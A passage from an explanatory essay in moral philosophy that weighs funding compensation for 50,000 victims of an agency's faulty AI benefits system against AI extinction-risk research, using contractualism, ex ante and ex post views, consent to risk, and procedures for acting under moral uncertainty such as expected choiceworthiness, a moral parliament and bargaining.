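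Wronging someone is more specific than acting wrongly. Floris (2026) explains in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future* that an act wrongs a person when it violates a duty owed to that person in particular. Suppose Ben has borrowed $100 from Maria and gives it to a charity instead of paying it back. He has wronged Maria, even if the charity does more good with the money than she would have. If he had never borrowed from her and chose not to give her $100, he would have failed to help her without wronging her. The 50,000 claimants are in Maria's position, since the law entitled them to the money.

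People who cause a harm also have a stronger duty to repair it than bystanders do. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist owes the cyclist's hospital costs, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere, but a passer-by doesn't. The fund is like the passer-by, because a separate agency withheld the benefits. If the $100 million belonged to that agency, Project A would repay a debt, and paying for safety research instead would not settle it. The agency might be justified in delaying repayment if the money were sure to prevent a catastrophe, but Project B is far from certain to do so.

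### Why some harms may not add up

Aggregation means adding up the gains and losses of different people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, tests it with a case in which a bystander can stop a runaway train before it runs over an unconscious man, but doing so will make all the passengers slightly late. Most people think that no number of late passengers would justify letting the man die, but if small delays add up without limit, a large enough number would justify it.

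Curran gives two further reasons to distrust such sums. Nobody experiences the total delay, since each passenger is only slightly late. It also seems disrespectful to the man to weigh other people's lateness against his life.

T. M. Scanlon built these ideas into contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), people may object only for personal reasons, so nobody can object that a policy lowers total welfare. A person's objection on their own behalf is called a complaint, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. An option is right if the strongest complaint against it is weaker than the strongest complaint against any other option.

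This rule can be too strict. If a doctor can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia, many people would save the ten, even though none of the ten has a complaint as strong as the dying person's. Alex Voorhoeve therefore allows some complaints to be added together. His rule is to satisfy the greatest total of complaints, weighted by strength, but count only those relevant to the strongest competing complaint.

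Under Curran's test, a smaller loss is relevant to a larger one only if a person would be allowed to refuse to suffer the smaller loss to save someone else from the larger. Nobody has to accept quadriplegia to save a stranger's life, so quadriplegia is relevant to death. Headaches are irrelevant to death, no matter how many people have them, because everyone should accept a headache to save a life.

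The test also applies to risks. In Curran's example, a man sees a child choking on the other side of a road where drivers have poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, and nobody else can help. Most people think he must cross. If so, a tiny risk of death is irrelevant when weighed against a likely death.

### The funding choice, complaint by complaint

If the board refuses Project B, each person on Earth loses a one-in-a-million chance of keeping 40 years of life.

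40 years × 1/1,000,000 = about 21 minutes

If the board refuses Project A, each victim loses half a healthy year, which is 12,500 times the 21 minutes of expected life that each person would give up for the project. Scanlon's rule therefore favours Project A. Voorhoeve's rule does too, because nobody could reasonably refuse to give up 21 minutes to give a stranger half a year. The 8.2 billion small complaints are irrelevant, so the board does not add them up.

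Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains the appeal of contractualism by imagining a conversation with a desperately poor person who may die because donors moved money from malaria prevention to existential risk. The board would have to tell each claimant that it had left them without their benefits to give everyone on Earth an average of 21 minutes.

A more effective policy would change the answer. The two complaints are equally strong when the policy lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points, because 1.25% of 40 years is half a year.

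0.5 ÷ 40 = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points

If a policy cut everyone's risk of death by more than 1.25 percentage points, a quarter of the 5 percent risk in the example, the people at risk would have the stronger complaint. Under Voorhoeve's rule, a smaller cut could be enough to favor them. A cut of a quarter of a percentage point is worth about five weeks of life to each person. If five weeks is relevant to half a year, the board can add up all 8.2 billion complaints, which easily outweigh those of 50,000 people.

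These figures use the average of 40 years left to live, but contractualism is concerned with the strongest complaint, which comes from the young. A child with 80 years left loses 42 minutes if the board refuses Project B, which makes the two complaints equal at 0.625 points.

Contractualism also has a consequence few people would accept. If Project A spent $100 million to restore half a healthy year to just one person, Scanlon's rule would still rank it above Project B. Voorhoeve's rule would give the same result, since 21 minutes is no more relevant to one person's half-year than to 50,000 people's.

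The answer also depends on how the board groups its decisions. Suppose governments could fund either 25,000 safety projects like B or 25,000 projects like A, each helping different people. The safety projects would together lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points and give everyone a year of expected life. The projects like A would give 1.25 billion people half a year each. If the board compares the two programmes as wholes, a person denied the safety programme has the stronger complaint, even though each safety project would lose if the board considered it separately.

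### Before or after the outcome

The figure of 21 minutes measures each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, an approach philosophers call the ex ante view. Those who take the rival ex post view look at the possible outcomes and ask how strong a complaint someone will have, whoever that turns out to be.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines.

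| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive in full health, and 1,000 children whose names are already known die |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1. He considers a single child, Ann, for whom a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to her and vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so the government can honestly tell each of them that it chose what was best for them. It could not say this to the 1,000 children who would be certain to die if it chose vaccine 3.

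On the ex post view, vaccine 2 is about as bad as vaccine 3. Some children will almost certainly die, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the government should choose vaccine 1. Scanlon originally took this view but later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

Rüger thinks he should not have. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces someone else to choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the box made of ordinary glass, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, made of heavier glass, the broken pieces disfigure the people inside and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. When everyone can see that a woman, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree she must be spared.

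Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage has these prospects:

Expected loss if he shoots at the ordinary box: 1/26 × 10 = 0.38

Expected loss if he shoots at the other 25: 25/26 × 0.5 = 0.48

Shooting at the ordinary box now gives everyone better prospects, so Frick's view implies that the person inside should die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference.

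Rüger starts with the known victim and keeps his answer when the names are hidden. In his island argument for fanaticism, Kowalczyk reverses this order, settling the choice while nobody knows who is on which island and keeping his answer once the names are known. Someone who is sure that Zeta should be spared therefore has a reason to doubt Kowalczyk's argument.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a compromise that discounts a person's complaint when the harm depends on real chance, but not when we are only ignorant of the facts. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside is certain to die and only their name is unknown, so their complaint is not discounted. This gives the answer Rüger wants. The compromise is harder to apply to Project B, because the one-in-a-million figure mostly reflects what the board doesn't know about AI, not a chance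 process like a coin toss.

The ex ante view also has trouble explaining why the agency owes the claimants anything. Suppose its AI system paid most people faster and gave each claimant only a small chance of a wrongful denial. The system might then have been a good bet for every claimant in advance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated for the harm they suffer. The view still favours Project A, because the victims have already lost their benefits when the board chooses, but it leaves out part of the reason for helping them.

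### When a disaster kills everyone or no one

The ex ante and ex post views clearly differ on risks that affect each person independently. For example, a faulty medical AI might give each person on Earth a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, and fixing it might cost $100 million. In advance, the fix is worth 21 minutes of life to each person, so the ex ante view favours Project A. The ex post view favours the fix, because without it about 8,200 people will almost certainly die, and each will lose 80 times as much as one of Project A's victims.

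Extinction is different because everyone dies together. Refusing Project B would result in either no deaths or 8.2 billion, never 8,200. Curran argues that the ex post view must then consider all 8.2 billion complaints of death, but discount each by the 99.9999 percent chance that the project would have made no difference. Each complaint is then again equivalent to losing 21 minutes of life, so the view favors Project A.

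| Danger | Judged before the outcome | Judged after the outcome, with Curran's discount |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one-in-a-million risk for each person | Project A | The safety fix |
| A one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction | Project A | Project A |

The discount is the most disputable step. Without it, someone taking the ex post view would compare a death with the loss of half a year and choose Project B however unlikely it was to help. Curran points out that ignoring the odds in this way would forbid almost everything. A new flight path over a remote island might save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the island's only inhabitant, and hardly anyone thinks that risk makes the route wrong.

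Curran also considers Kowalczyk's suggestion to decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. The board would then treat the 8.2 billion complaints as full complaints of death when deciding what is relevant. Added up and discounted, they would equal about 8,200 deaths, and Project B would win. The order of the two steps therefore determines which project the ex post view favours. Curran replies that Kowalczyk's method fails in the island case, because the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to a death and so would never be counted.

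### The volcano problem

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran raises a serious problem for complaint-based theories. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or pay for treatment that will save one patient, Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think the government should do it. But each resident faces only a tiny risk, so these theories favour treating Donald.

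Curran's first defence is that governments should judge whole programmes. A government that protects many places from many natural disasters can expect to save lives eventually, even if no single project is likely to. Curran doubts that this would work for existential risk, because the programme would need an impractical number of projects. Curran also admits two weaknesses in the defence. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving many lives seems well worth funding, but the strict rule would still rank one certain rescue above it. And a useless project could be justified by adding it to a successful programme.

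Curran's second defence distinguishes between reasons why an effort may have a low chance of helping. A good evacuation plan may not help because the volcano may not erupt, but the plan will work if it does, and an eruption becomes more likely over a longer period. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe in the far future have a low chance of helping because people have little control over what happens then.

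Project B has a similar weakness, even though the people it might save are alive today. If the risk of extinction is 5 percent, the project would have only a one in 50,000 chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. A proven way to shut down a dangerous AI system would be more like the evacuation plan. Curran's argument therefore counts much more against safety projects that will probably fail when they are needed than against those that would probably work.

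Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* ends by suggesting that there may be no moral theory that always requires us to save the man on the track and also allows us to prevent rare catastrophes.

### Who could complain of extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates going extinct, which is the process of dying out, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if AI killed people against their will. They disagree about whether being extinct would be bad as well:

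- **Equivalence views** hold that extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about.
- **Further-loss views** add the loss of everything that would have come later, such as future happiness, art and science.
- **Pro-extinctionist views** hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of their supporters reject killing people to bring it about.

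These views differ on whether it would be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. On an equivalence view, nothing bad would have happened, while the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Contractualism leads to the same conclusion as the equivalence view. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction if it did no involuntary harm to people alive now.

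If AI kills everyone, each of the 8.2 billion victims has a complaint. Living people might also suffer from knowing that nothing they care about will continue, and Torres thinks this could make extinction worse for its victims than other disasters. People who are never born have no complaint on this account, because never being born makes nobody worse off.

Even if people who are never born could complain, it would make little difference to a theory that limits aggregation. A one-in-a-million chance of a 100-year life is worth about 53 minutes of life. Each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ possible future people would have a complaint of that size, which is too small to be relevant to the loss of half a year, so the huge number of people that dominates expected value calculations makes no difference.

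Torres holds an equivalence view and told the AMA Journal of Ethics (2025) that preventing extinction should not take strong priority over preventing other catastrophes, such as global poverty and climate change. This follows if the only reason to prioritize preventing extinction is the loss of future generations. But Torres also calls extinction the worst possible catastrophe because it would kill the most people, which is still a strong reason to prevent it.

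In a published reply, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) argues that Torres reviews too little literature to claim that other philosophers have neglected the subject, and doesn't explain why these are the three main positions. Vilaça also thinks that Torres relies too much on imagined scenarios, and that people should divide their "finite pool of worry" (a phrase from earlier work by Agar and Vilaça) according to evidence instead of giving most of it to dramatic threats such as superintelligence. Vilaça has a personal stake, since Torres had linked a paper Vilaça co-wrote to "digital eugenics", a label Vilaça rejects. The criticisms of the literature review are reasonable, but none of them undermines the distinction between going extinct and being extinct. Vilaça also grants that the overview may be a useful introduction.

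### People who do not exist yet

Some existential risks would leave future people alive but badly off, for example under a permanent dictatorship. Those people could complain, and Floris argues that present people can wrong them even before they exist. Suppose people today choose trivial benefits for themselves over slowing climate change, and a later generation happens to fix the problem. People in the distant future suffer no harm, but Floris thinks present people have still wronged them by ignoring their claims. On Floris's view, distant future people already have rights as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist.

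However, Floris denies that expected people now have the same moral status as living people. He argues that if one thing is valuable only because of another, the second is more valuable. For example, the opportunity to educate poor children matters only because educating them does, so educating them matters more. Similarly, he argues, being an expected person matters only because being a person does.

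Although future people have a weaker status on Floris's view, protecting them from disaster still outweighs a trivial benefit today. But if the alternative is to feed people who are hungry now, the interests on both sides are equally weighty, and Floris would help the hungry. He concludes that his view rules out strong longtermism but allows the milder kind.

The difference in status may not deserve so much weight. If someone buries a bomb that will explode in 200 years, its victims will be full persons when it kills them. Apart from any doubt about whether people will be there, the bomber seems to have as strong a reason not to bury it as if it would explode tomorrow. If the board has already allowed for that doubt in its probabilities, giving those people a lower status as well may count the doubt twice. Floris's ranking also does not help the board choose between two projects for people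 who are alive now.

Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that longtermism conflicts less with justice and equality than it first appears. Future people cannot vote or trade, so present institutions easily neglect them. They also think longtermism is easier to defend for institutions than for individuals, because a legislator is supposed to be impartial, while a parent may put their own children first. In a later version, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) define institutional longtermism as the view that people should give "significant weight" to institutions' very long-term effects. This is easier to accept than the 2022 definition, which made the long-term future a key moral priority in designing institutions.

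Their most useful point for complaint-based theories is that institutions are much more likely to make a difference than individuals are. A single grant will almost never lower everyone's risk of death by 1.25 percentage points, but an international agreement on dangerous AI might. A contractualist could then reject Project B and still support the agreement.

### Risk imposed without consent

So far, the injustice has all been on Project A's side of the comparison. But people who build dangerous AI may also wrong everyone whose life they put at risk, even if the disaster never comes. A drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed nobody, but most people would say the driver had no right to endanger others on the road.

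Häggström (2025) makes this case in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver asks a family whether he should try to jump a gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would obviously refuse, but at least the driver asked. Writing before GPT-5 came out, Häggström compares this with the decision by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to release the model. Altman had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whom Häggström thinks such decisions put at risk.

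The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. He calls this their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent. If each person has 40 years left to live, a 2 percent risk means an expected loss of nearly ten months per person, more than each of Project A's victims loses. Aaronson accepts this risk because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström adds that companies must not apply such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. At 2 percent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

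People can be wronged by a gamble that favours them, although on the ex ante view nobody has a complaint if the gamble is good for everyone. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking wrongs the patient, even if the operation was likely to help and went well. This is a problem for Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery, since patients normally get to decide whether to have an operation.

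Consent cannot work in quite the same way for a whole society. If everyone had a veto, one person could block any large project, and Häggström accepts that this would stop most technological progress. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. Without that, he thinks going ahead seems "like an injustice against all of us". Elections wouldn't fully solve the problem, because AI developed in one country can kill people elsewhere who had no vote.

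The seriousness of this injustice depends partly on the size of the risk. People who drive to work impose tiny risks on strangers without asking permission. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a billion could reasonably see no injustice. Häggström thinks the current risk is well above 10 percent and wants developers to prove that a system is safe enough before they release it.

If Häggström is right, victims of injustice would benefit from both projects. But Project A gives 50,000 people back what they lost, while Project B removes only 1/50,000 of a risk that everyone faces without having agreed to it, and leaves them exposed to the rest. A project that gave the public a real say over whether companies may build such systems would do far more to address the lack of consent, even if it reduced the risk no more than Project B does.

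## Acting when unsure which moral theory is right

A board member might be convinced both by the argument for adding up future lives and by the argument for listening to the strongest complaint, and be unsure which to follow. Learning more about AI would not settle this, because the doubt is about ethics. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the nets would do, but not whether she has to buy them, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

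Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. The board faces factual uncertainty about how far Project B lowers the risk of extinction, and moral uncertainty about whether a person who is never born has lost anything.

Some philosophers think people should do what the true moral theory requires, even if they cannot know which theory that is. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) find this answer unhelpful to anyone who is in doubt.

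### Three views of the same two projects

With the figures used so far, Project B is the better choice even if only living people count. To make the choice depend on the moral view, suppose Project B lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the original effect.

Counting living people: 8.2 billion × 1/100,000,000 × 40 years = 3,280 life-years

Counting 10¹⁶ future people: 10¹⁶ × 1/100,000,000 × 100 years = 10 billion life-years

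The board divides its credence among three views. The total view adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live.

| View | Credence | Project A, in life-years | Project B, in life-years | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10% | 25,000 | 10 billion | B |
| Only people alive now count | 50% | 25,000 | 3,280 | A |
| Complaint-based view | 40% | 25,000 | 0 | A |

The last row needs an assumption, because a complaint-based view doesn't normally produce totals. Refusing Project B shortens each living person's expected life by about 13 seconds, which is too little to count against a victim's half-year, so the table gives Project B a value of zero. Project A has the same value as under the other views.

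### Following the most likely theory

The simplest procedure is to pick the theory with the highest credence and do what it recommends. The view that counts only living people has the highest credence, at 50 percent, so Project A gets the whole $100 million. This procedure doesn't require comparing one theory's units with another's.

But the answer depends on how finely the board divides its theories. Suppose it notices six slightly different versions of the view that counts only living people and five of the complaint-based view, each with a credence of about 8 percent. The total view, at 10 percent, is now the most likely single theory, so the whole budget goes to Project B, even though the board has not changed its mind about whether future people count.

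The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose counting two versions of a theory as the same theory only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the versions disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have very little credence in even their favourite theory. They imagine someone with 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of the priority view. This person would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions recommended the opposite.

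The board could instead choose the option most likely to be right, no matter how many theories support it, which is Project A, at 90 percent. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. In another of their examples, Susan gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzees' welfare matters a great deal and the view that it doesn't matter at all. She has three options: two are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain it is wrong.

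### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A driver who thinks there is probably nobody around a blind corner should still slow down, because hitting someone would be much worse than arriving late. They argue that people should likewise consider both how likely a moral theory is to be right and how much would be at stake if it were.

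An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by one's credence in each.

Expected choiceworthiness = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Each c is the credence in one theory, and each w is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory. With the figures in the table, the two projects come out like this:

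Project A: 0.1 × 25,000 + 0.5 × 25,000 + 0.4 × 25,000 = 25,000

Project B: 0.1 × 10 billion + 0.5 × 3,280 + 0.4 × 0 = about 1 billion

Project B scores 40,000 times as high as Project A and gets all the money, although the board is 90 percent confident that Project A is better. The board would have to choose Project B even if it thought the total view had only a 1 in 400,000 chance of being correct.

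### Putting different theories on one scale

The calculation assumes that a life-year on one theory is worth the same as a life-year on another. This is hard to justify, because a theory can rank options and compare the sizes of the differences between them without providing a unit that other theories share. Doubling every number in a theory leaves its recommendations unchanged but doubles its influence on the average.

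MacAskill and colleagues show how the obvious way to set an exchange rate between two theories, using a case on which they agree, can fail. Utilitarians value a life in proportion to its length, if all years are equally good. Suppose one version of the priority view values it at the square root of its length. A drug would give a patient nine more years, and both theories agree that saving two such patients is twice as good as saving one.

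| Patient's age | Gain on utilitarianism | Gain on the priority view | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 = about 0.54 | about 17 to 1 |

The exchange rate depends on which patients the theories are compared on, so there is no single correct one.

The total view and the view that counts only living people are easier to compare because they share the same account of what is good for a person and differ only in who counts. It therefore seems natural that a year of life for someone alive today should have the same value on both. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison intuitively obvious, and the worked example relies on it.

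But this may not be the only reasonable comparison. In their discussion of vegetarianism, MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who comes to believe that animals matter as much as humans. That person could conclude either that animals matter far more than they had thought or that humans matter far less. The board could treat future people in a similar way by assuming that the two views agree about how bad extinction would be but disagree about how much of that badness each lost life accounts for. Project B would then be worth 3,280 on both views, and Project A would be worth almost nothing on the total view.

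Project A: 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 25,000 + 0.4 × 25,000 = 22,500

Project B: 0.1 × 3,280 + 0.5 × 3,280 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,968

Project A now scores far higher, though the facts and credences haven't changed. Oddly, this scale makes a living person's suffering matter less on the total view the more future people there are. The board may also be unsure which scale to use, and a little doubt is enough to put Project B ahead again. If the board assigns just a hundredth of its credence in the total view to the original scale, that adds 10 million to Project B's score.

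The complaint-based view is the hardest to compare with the others because it doesn't add up benefits. Project A would be the better choice if it mattered 100,000 times as much on that view as the table assumes. No agreed fact rules out a multiplier that large, though it sounds extreme.

For theories with no common measure, MacAskill and colleagues recommend setting the units so that each theory's scores for the options have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread. Variance voting, as they call it, is meant to give equally likely theories equal influence. Theories that do share a scale count as a group. If the board used this rule to choose between the two projects, it would have to stretch the complaint-based view's scores to match the huge spread of the total view's scores. The complaint-based view's 40 percent would then outweigh the total view's 10 percent, and the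 money would go to Project A.

### When one high-stakes theory decides everything

Greaves and Ord show that the total view's dominance in the worked example is part of a general pattern. As the number of possible future people grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit, while on most rival views it stays below a fixed amount. If the future is large enough, the total view will therefore determine which option to choose, even for someone with very low credence in it.

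They illustrate this with a choice about extinction in which humanity is expected to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only living people opposes it. Someone who thinks the total view is more than about a hundredth as likely as the other view should therefore accept the sacrifice. In a similar example about settling other planets, the ratio is 100 million to one.

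These ratios also assume that both views give the same value to a living person's well-being. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that the total view dominates much less easily if the scale gives each theory equal influence.

The best argument for letting the total view dominate the decision is ordinary prudence. Greaves and Ord point out that people lock their bicycles even when the chance of theft on a given day is below 5 percent, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing a bicycle. Similarly, choosing Project A sacrifices about 10 billion expected life-years if the total view is correct, while choosing Project B sacrifices at most 25,000 if another view is correct.

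But a cyclist can value both the bicycle and the trouble of locking it in money, whereas the board has to choose the scale that makes one theory's losses look so much larger than another's. That theory's dominance is much more convincing if there are independent reasons for choosing that scale.

The result in the example also depends heavily on the forecast of future extinction risk. In Thorstad's simplest model, where a 5 percent risk of extinction recurs every century, Project B would be worth 164,000 life-years on the total view instead of 10 billion.

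Project B: 0.1 × 164,000 + 0.5 × 3,280 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,040

That is less than Project A's 25,000, so Project A gets the money, even though Project B is still better on the total view alone. But the board may also be unsure of this forecast, and a 1 percent chance that the future contains 10¹⁶ people would put Project B far ahead again. Much of the dominance therefore comes from fanaticism within the total view, which lets small chances of enormous outcomes decide, and people who believe that future lives count can still reject that.

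High stakes need not favour preventing extinction. On a critical-level view, adding a person to the world is good only if that person's life is better than some threshold. Greaves and Ord show that equal credence in the total view and a critical-level view works like a single critical-level view with half the threshold. If most future lives fell below that lower threshold, adding more people would make things worse, and the enormous number of future people would be a reason against Project B.

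Absolute moral rules cause an even bigger problem. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost sure he should, but gives 1 percent credence to a theory on which lying is always wrong. If breaking an absolute rule counts as infinitely bad, Doug must let the ten people die. By the same reasoning, a small credence in an absolute duty to repair injustice would send everything to Project A, however many future people were at stake. Someone with some credence in absolute duties on both sides would get no answer.

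MacAskill and colleagues suggest that such theories may only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. If so, they cannot overwhelm the other theories. They also point out that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, since nobody can completely rule out an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both problems, but think nobody has found a fully satisfactory one.

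It is sometimes reasonable to let a high-stakes theory decide what to do even if it is probably wrong, just as it is reasonable to lock a bicycle even if theft is unlikely. A theory held with 10 percent credence deserves considerable weight. But a procedure that still lets the theory decide at a credence of 1 in 400,000 requires more precision than anyone's moral opinions have.

### A moral parliament

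Bostrom (2009) proposed a different way to limit the power of any one theory, using a metaphor that he said seemed roughly right. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

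In an example comparing the procedures, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 percent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 percent to a view that includes pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that includes all animals, and 20 percent to a rule against eating pork.

- **Pork pie** is what Kira would enjoy most, and the most likely theory recommends it.
- **Linguine with clams** is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent.
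- **Lentil curry** is probably what the parliament would choose, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

In an ordinary majority vote, a group with 51 percent of the seats could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Even a small group can then threaten the others with a result they would hate, so everyone has a reason to compromise. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the person never has to act on an option that hardly any delegates supported.

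In the funding choice, the total view has 10 of the 100 delegates. If the only options are to give everything to Project A or everything to Project B, Project A wins by 90 votes to 10. But suppose there is also a Project C, which would restore 95 percent of what each victim lost and reduce extinction risk by a quarter as much as Project B. All the delegates would prefer Project C to a lottery with a 90 percent chance of Project A and a 10 percent chance of Project B. The parliament could therefore agree on Project C, whereas following the most likely theory would mean funding Project A and maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean funding Project B.

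The parliament needs no common scale, and a theory cannot gain delegates by declaring that everything is at stake. But its decisions can go round in circles. Suppose three theories have a third of the delegates each and rank three options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Theory 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Theory 3 | Z | X | Y |

In a moral parliament, where delegates represent different moral theories, majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. Someone who follows the parliament in a series of separate choices could then end up with a result that is worse on every theory than another series would have produced. Letting the delegates settle a lifetime of decisions at once would avoid this, but nobody could work out what they would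 agree to.

Newberry and Ord accept that this problem is closely connected to the parliament's resistance to high-stakes theories. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead which implies that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless or too timid about long shots, or else allow circular preferences.

### Bargaining over the budget

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the decision as a negotiation, without voting, between parts of one person, each committed to a different theory. They use a version of the mathematician John Nash's solution for bargaining between people, which multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them and gives more weight to parties with more bargaining power.

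Score of an agreement = g₁^c₁ × g₂^c₂ × … × gₙ^cₙ

Each g is the gain on one theory compared with reaching no agreement, and each c is the credence in that theory. Suppose that without an agreement neither project gets any money, that half the money does half as much good, and that each view cares only about its preferred project. If a is the share of the budget that goes to Project A, the score is:

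a^0.9 × (1 − a)^0.1

Giving everything to either project scores zero, because at least one view then gains nothing. An even split scores 0.50, and giving 90 percent to Project A scores highest, at 0.72. Counting the small benefit that Project B brings to living people lowers Project A's best share only to about 89 percent.

The total view's enormous numbers don't affect this result. Multiplying all of one theory's gains by a million multiplies every agreement's score by the same factor, so the best agreement stays the same.

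The main objection to bargaining is that the total view would get the same 10 percent even if the future held a thousand times fewer people and its supporters had much less to lose. The outcome also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and on whether they bargain over one decision or many at once. When they bargain over many, they can give way on minor matters and insist on the ones they care about most.

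Cotton-Barratt and Greaves found bargaining somewhat less prone to domination by unlikely theories, but tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was better overall. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open, because maximising expected choiceworthiness has many of the same advantages if the scale used to compare theories gives them more equal influence.

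A simpler approach is to give each theory a share of the money equal to one's credence in it. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings and has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health over future generations. Global health would then start with 60 percent of her donations. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a bargaining model that supports such splits. They think dividing donations in proportion to credence is common sense for a donor torn between two theories, particularly when the charities don't affect each other's work.

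A parliament could also adopt this rule. The table shows where the $100 million would go under each procedure.

| Procedure | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely theory, counting three theories | $100 million | $0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, if the theories agree about the value of a living person's life-year | $0 | $100 million |
| Expected choiceworthiness, if the total view and the view that counts only living people agree about how bad extinction is | $100 million | $0 |
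| Parliament choosing between A and B | $100 million | $0 |
| Parliament that splits the budget by credence | $90 million | $10 million |

If effects grow in proportion to spending, the split in the last row restores benefits to 45,000 people and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion. But if Project B needed at least $50 million to achieve anything, splitting the budget this way would waste $10 million. A fund with the same budget every year could avoid this by giving Project B its whole budget one year in ten.

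### Which compromises people prefer

Philosophers in this debate mostly rely on their own intuitions about particular cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested other people's. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted to know which of three proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one case, the proposals would lower the cost of a medical visit by different amounts. Two of them were:

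| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the gains favours the unequal proposal, while multiplying them, as Nash's solution does, favours the equal one. Moore and colleagues focused on cases where the two methods disagreed. Without any visual aid, 54 percent of participants' choices were for the proposal with the highest product and 17 percent for the one with the highest sum. With a chart designed to make the sums easy to see, the figures were 76 percent and 12 percent.

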